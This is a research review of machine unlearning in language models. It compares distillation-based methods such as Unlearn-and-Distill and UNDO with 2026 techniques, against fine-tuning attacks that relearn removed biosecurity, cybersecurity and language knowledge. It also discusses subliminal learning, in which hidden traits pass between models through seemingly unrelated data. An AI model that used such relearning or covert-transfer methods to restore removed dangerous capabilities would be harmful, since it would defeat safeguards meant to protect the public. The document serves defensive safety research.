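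It also matters which weights training can change. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained tiny networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature. When they froze the compressing half, the networks' output became useless for detecting that feature (AUROC 0.505), but restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised the AUROC to 0.815. When they let the compressing half change as well, restoring the bias no longer worked, because the feature had interfered with the others and training had made its signal much weaker. A more flexible classifier could still detect it, with an AUROC of 0.72. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, and Student (Reference) relearned Korean quickly even though all its weights were free to change.

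Reaching the oracle's internal state may also require learning something new. Dolgova and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that can use either an easy shortcut or a harder pattern. The shortcut works on all the data. The harder pattern works on the retain data but is reversed in the forget data, and the two groups cancel out, so a model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget data learns to rely on the harder pattern, however small the forget set was. Training the original model on random labels never makes it rely on that pattern. Gradient ascent eventually does, but in some settings it takes almost as long as retraining from scratch. This fits Lee's suspicion that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be impossible.

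## How far a freshly initialized student is protected

Student (Random) relearned about as slowly as the oracle it had copied, but that doesn't directly help developers, who could simply release a true oracle if they had one. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a model that developers can make, using one of the ordinary unlearning methods. A fresh student inherits none of the weights that let such a model relearn quickly, but it might still pick up some of the capability from the model's outputs.

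### Unlearn-and-Distill

In Unlearn-and-Distill, developers first unlearn the reference model with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, which takes little training and, in the language version, labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. They then train a randomly initialized model of the same design to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the whole pretraining mixture, including the Korean. This text needs no labels because the unlearned model's probabilities are the target. Building an oracle would require sorting the entire training set.

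Under the same 500-step attack, the students relearned more slowly than their teachers in both tasks and with all three unlearning methods. Some relearned nearly as slowly as the oracle, although these students imitated an oracle poorly. The MaxEnt student, for example, learned to copy its teacher's almost uniform guesses on Korean text, yet it was much harder to retrain than its teacher. Student (Reference) imitated a true oracle almost perfectly but relearned quickly. The starting weights evidently mattered more than how well the student imitated an oracle.

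The teacher still matters. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher got only 62 percent of addition and subtraction problems right and still got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems right. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80 percent and 1.3 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's protection depends on how cleanly its teacher separates the two capabilities, but this is a single bad case, and RMU may have some other problem.

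*DUET* (2026) offers some support. Its method uses a teacher steered by a prompt, but it also tests a teacher damaged by gradient ascent. Students that copied all of the damaged teacher's outputs forgot poorly and lost much of their general knowledge. Students that copied only its outputs on forget data did better, but still worse than students of the prompted teacher.

### Leakage through the teacher's probabilities

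An oracle has no knowledge of Korean to transfer to a student, but an unlearned teacher might transfer some through the probabilities it gives to tokens that never appear in the text.

Addie Foote, one of the paper's core contributors, gave an example in the comments on the team's Alignment Forum summary. Suppose a model knows that a company has data centers in two places, and its developers want it to forget one location. They delete every sentence that mentions that location, then distill the model into a student on the remaining text. One remaining sentence names the other location. Where the name appears, the teacher gives both places a high probability, so the student learns both, even though its training text mentions only one.

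In Foote's example, the teacher has not undergone unlearning. Unlearning should lower the probability of the forbidden location, but it uses a small set of examples and may miss some contexts. The team ran into this problem with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled that model into another small model, which was vulnerable to relearning. Trees can come up in almost any children's story, whereas Korean text is easy to tell from English.

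Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, measured how much a teacher's probabilities can reveal. They trained a GPT-2 model to memorize 6,000 random number sequences, each with a label drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Since the labels were random, no rule could predict the remaining ones, and guessing would get 0.1 percent right. Students trained on 20 percent of the sequences got 21 percent of the others right, those trained on half got 52 percent, and those trained on 80 percent got 65 percent.

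A linear classifier with two classes shows how this is possible. Its output is a weighted sum of the input's d numbers, so each teacher output gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's d weights. With d independent equations, all the weights are determined, and the student can reproduce the teacher's answer to any input. In an experiment with d = 1,600, the teacher memorized about 2,000 examples. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for four fifths of them, just over 1,600, got at least 99 percent of the rest right.

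In another experiment, on small neural networks, Behrens and Zdeborová removed all inputs from one class from the students' training data. Students could still learn something about that class from the probabilities the teacher gave it on other inputs. Removing those probabilities reduced what students learned about the class much more than removing the inputs did. This suggests that changing the teacher's outputs is a better defense than filtering the student's text.

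These figures probably overstate the danger for Unlearn-and-Distill. The teachers had not unlearned anything, and the GPT-2 students started from pretrained weights, as their teacher did. Behrens and Zdeborová also used a temperature of 20, meaning they divided the teacher's scores by 20 before converting them to probabilities. This makes small differences between unlikely labels much easier for the student to learn. Foote says her team used a temperature of 1.

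### Subliminal learning

In his personal account of the project, Lee gave another reason to trust a freshly initialized student. In *subliminal learning*, a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to prefer the same animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this, found that it failed when teacher and student started from different weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. Lee concluded that hidden traits would not reach a freshly initialized student.

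In October 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can also pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually more weakly. When small Pythia models learned from numbers written by a teacher built on the same model, 97 percent of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run. Among those runs, the preferred animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

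But Unlearn-and-Distill trains on probabilities, and a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage there. Much of the transfer in that setting looks like the leakage in Foote's example. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the tokens the student had to match, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Unlearning targets probabilities like these, so a well-unlearned teacher may pass on little.

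The students in these experiments were pretrained rather than randomly initialized. Students taken after 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, which supports Lee's view. But students could acquire the preference for bears by step 4,000, less than 3 percent of the way through pretraining. A student that starts from random weights might therefore become receptive early in a long distillation run and spend the rest of it learning from the same teacher. It is unclear whether a skill such as Korean can pass between models as easily as this preference.

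### UNDO and its cost

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student's starting weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a typical setting, the student keeps 40 percent of each old weight and adds 6 percent of a random one. Distillation then repairs the damage, stopping when the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on retain data or has been through the pretraining data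 once.

To compare settings, the researchers scored robustness from 0, for a model that relearns as fast as the unlearned teacher, to 1, for one that relearns as slowly as the oracle. Raising α increased both robustness and the amount of repair needed, while the choice of β mattered little. UNDO reached half of the oracle's robustness with about 30 percent of the training steps needed to build the oracle, and matched the oracle with 60 to 80 percent. These percentages understate the compute required, since the teacher also has to process the text at each step. A teacher of the same size adds about a third, so 30 percent of the steps takes about 40 percent of the compute.

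The researchers then tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B with the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They used α = 0.25 and no noise, which only shrinks every weight by a quarter. UNDO made the unlearned models more resistant to relearning in every case, even though the attacker could choose among several kinds of training data and could damage the weights before fine-tuning. But it also lowered general knowledge:

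| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The last figure is what guessing would get. Overall, UNDO balanced general knowledge and resistance about as well as other methods, whereas it had done clearly better on Korean and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues blame too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of what Google had used to train the model. On the language task, α = 0.6 had required about 35 percent of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the longer distillation. The WMDP results are also weak evidence about fresh students, because the student kept three quarters of every weight. The evidence on fresh students still comes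 from the small language and arithmetic models.

### Roger's objections

Fabien Roger, whose work with Deeb had shown how easily fine-tuning recovers unlearned facts, raised two objections in the forum discussion. One was the amount of compute required. Roger had hoped that about 1 percent of pretraining compute might be enough for nearly perfect robustness, and called using 30 percent for half the robustness "brutally expensive".

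The team replied that no such trade-off had been available before and that their attack was very strong. Foote added that the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously. Roger had expected distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and Foote was also surprised that it took about as much as pretraining. She suspected that the cause was the temperature setting, or that the original models had been trained too briefly. Companies that already distill their models would only need to add the unlearning step. Roger accepted that a partial run of UNDO, which takes less compute, could be useful for checking a plan before doing a full distillation.

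Roger also objected that Unlearn-and-Distill may be a roundabout way of filtering data. On this view, an RMU model produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise behaves like the original. Distilling it would then be much the same as using a classifier to filter out the harmful text and distilling the original model on the rest.

The team answered that unlearning needs very few labels. Roger pointed out that a classifier can also learn from a few labels and then sort the remaining text. The team also argued that developers can observe a model's harmful behavior and keep unlearning until it stops, whereas developers who filter data discover what they missed only after training. Roger doubted that this check was reliable, because a model might refuse to help with bioweapons but still predict the relevant pretraining text well, and distillation would pass that ability to the student.

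Foote's best reply concerned leakage. A classifier removes harmful passages but leaves the original teacher's probabilities on harmless ones unchanged, whereas unlearning might change those too. Roger thought, with about 60 percent confidence, that RMU would hardly change them, but the team had not tested this.

Their preliminary results partly support each side. On Korean, both distilling the original model on filtered text and Unlearn-and-Distill worked. On TinyStories, both had trouble, as Roger's view would predict, but in different ways. After filtering, the student could perform the forbidden task straight away, while the student of the unlearned teacher was vulnerable to retraining. Unlearning may therefore have removed some of the leakage. A dangerous subject within biology would be a much better test of the two approaches, because it seems closer to trees in children's stories than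 to Korean in English text.

### Cheaper methods from 2026

Lee drew a stronger conclusion than the paper did, writing in his personal account of the project that he suspected no method can make a trained model robustly forget without a lot of compute. He reasoned that the same weights support many behaviors, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of what the others depend on. He thought a method had to do enough damage to have any chance of working, and that even then it might fail. He based this judgment on experience, not a proof.

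Several methods published since then report much better resistance without reinitializing the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first looked at which changes relearning undoes. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in most others. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes them along the few high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Using a simplified linear model, they estimate the fraction of a change that T steps of relearning will reverse as

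1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the high-variance directions when it computes the unlearning loss, so that training changes the others.

They added MCU to MLP Breaking, which pushes some of a model's internal outputs away from their original directions. They also tested it with two earlier techniques. CIR filters common directions out of the weight updates, and SAM looks for weights that small changes won't disturb. On cybersecurity questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6 percent:

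| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 |

MCU did little by itself, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. CIR did better with SAM than with MCU, though MCU came out ahead on biology, where accuracy after the attack was 26.4 percent with MCU and 31.4 percent with SAM. The best models in both subjects lost less than one point on MMLU. Lee's account gives no reason to expect such good results from a method that uses so little compute.

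The attack, however, was much smaller than Lee's. Xiao and colleagues followed Deeb and Roger's design, using four fifths of the facts for the attack and the rest for the test. The full cybersecurity set has 203 questions with three short sentences each, so the attacker made 100 passes over fewer than 500 sentences, probably about 10,000 tokens. The test covered only about 40 questions. They also tried a more direct attack that trains the model to restore the original's activations, and MCU with CIR resisted that well too.

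Two methods from November 2026 were also tested against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on 60 examples from the forget set. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 63 percent, close to the original model's, after unlearning with plain NPO, but only to 36 percent after unlearning with the new method. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. A model unlearned with its version of NPO stayed close to the paper's true oracle throughout relearning, but the attacker had only a tenth of the forget set.

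| Study | What the attacker trains on |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | About 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fewer than 500 short sentences, 100 times |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Up to 60 examples |
| *Spectral Unlearning* | A random tenth of the forget set |

A small attack can show whether facts remain in a model, but it reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with more text. Lee and colleagues cite TAR, an earlier defense that resisted most of the attacks its designers tried but failed completely against a few.

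The new results weaken Lee's claim that existing methods don't work, at least for collections of facts under light attack. They don't test his prediction about strong attackers and broad skills. In the forum discussion, the team suggested that facts may be easier to remove because a model often stores them in particular places, while a general ability such as deception probably depends on many parts. A direct test would be to apply CIR with MCU or SAM to the Korean reference model, then run the full 500-step attack on both the resulting model and the oracle. If the resulting model relearned Korean as slowly as the oracle, Lee's prediction would be wrong for at least one broad skill.
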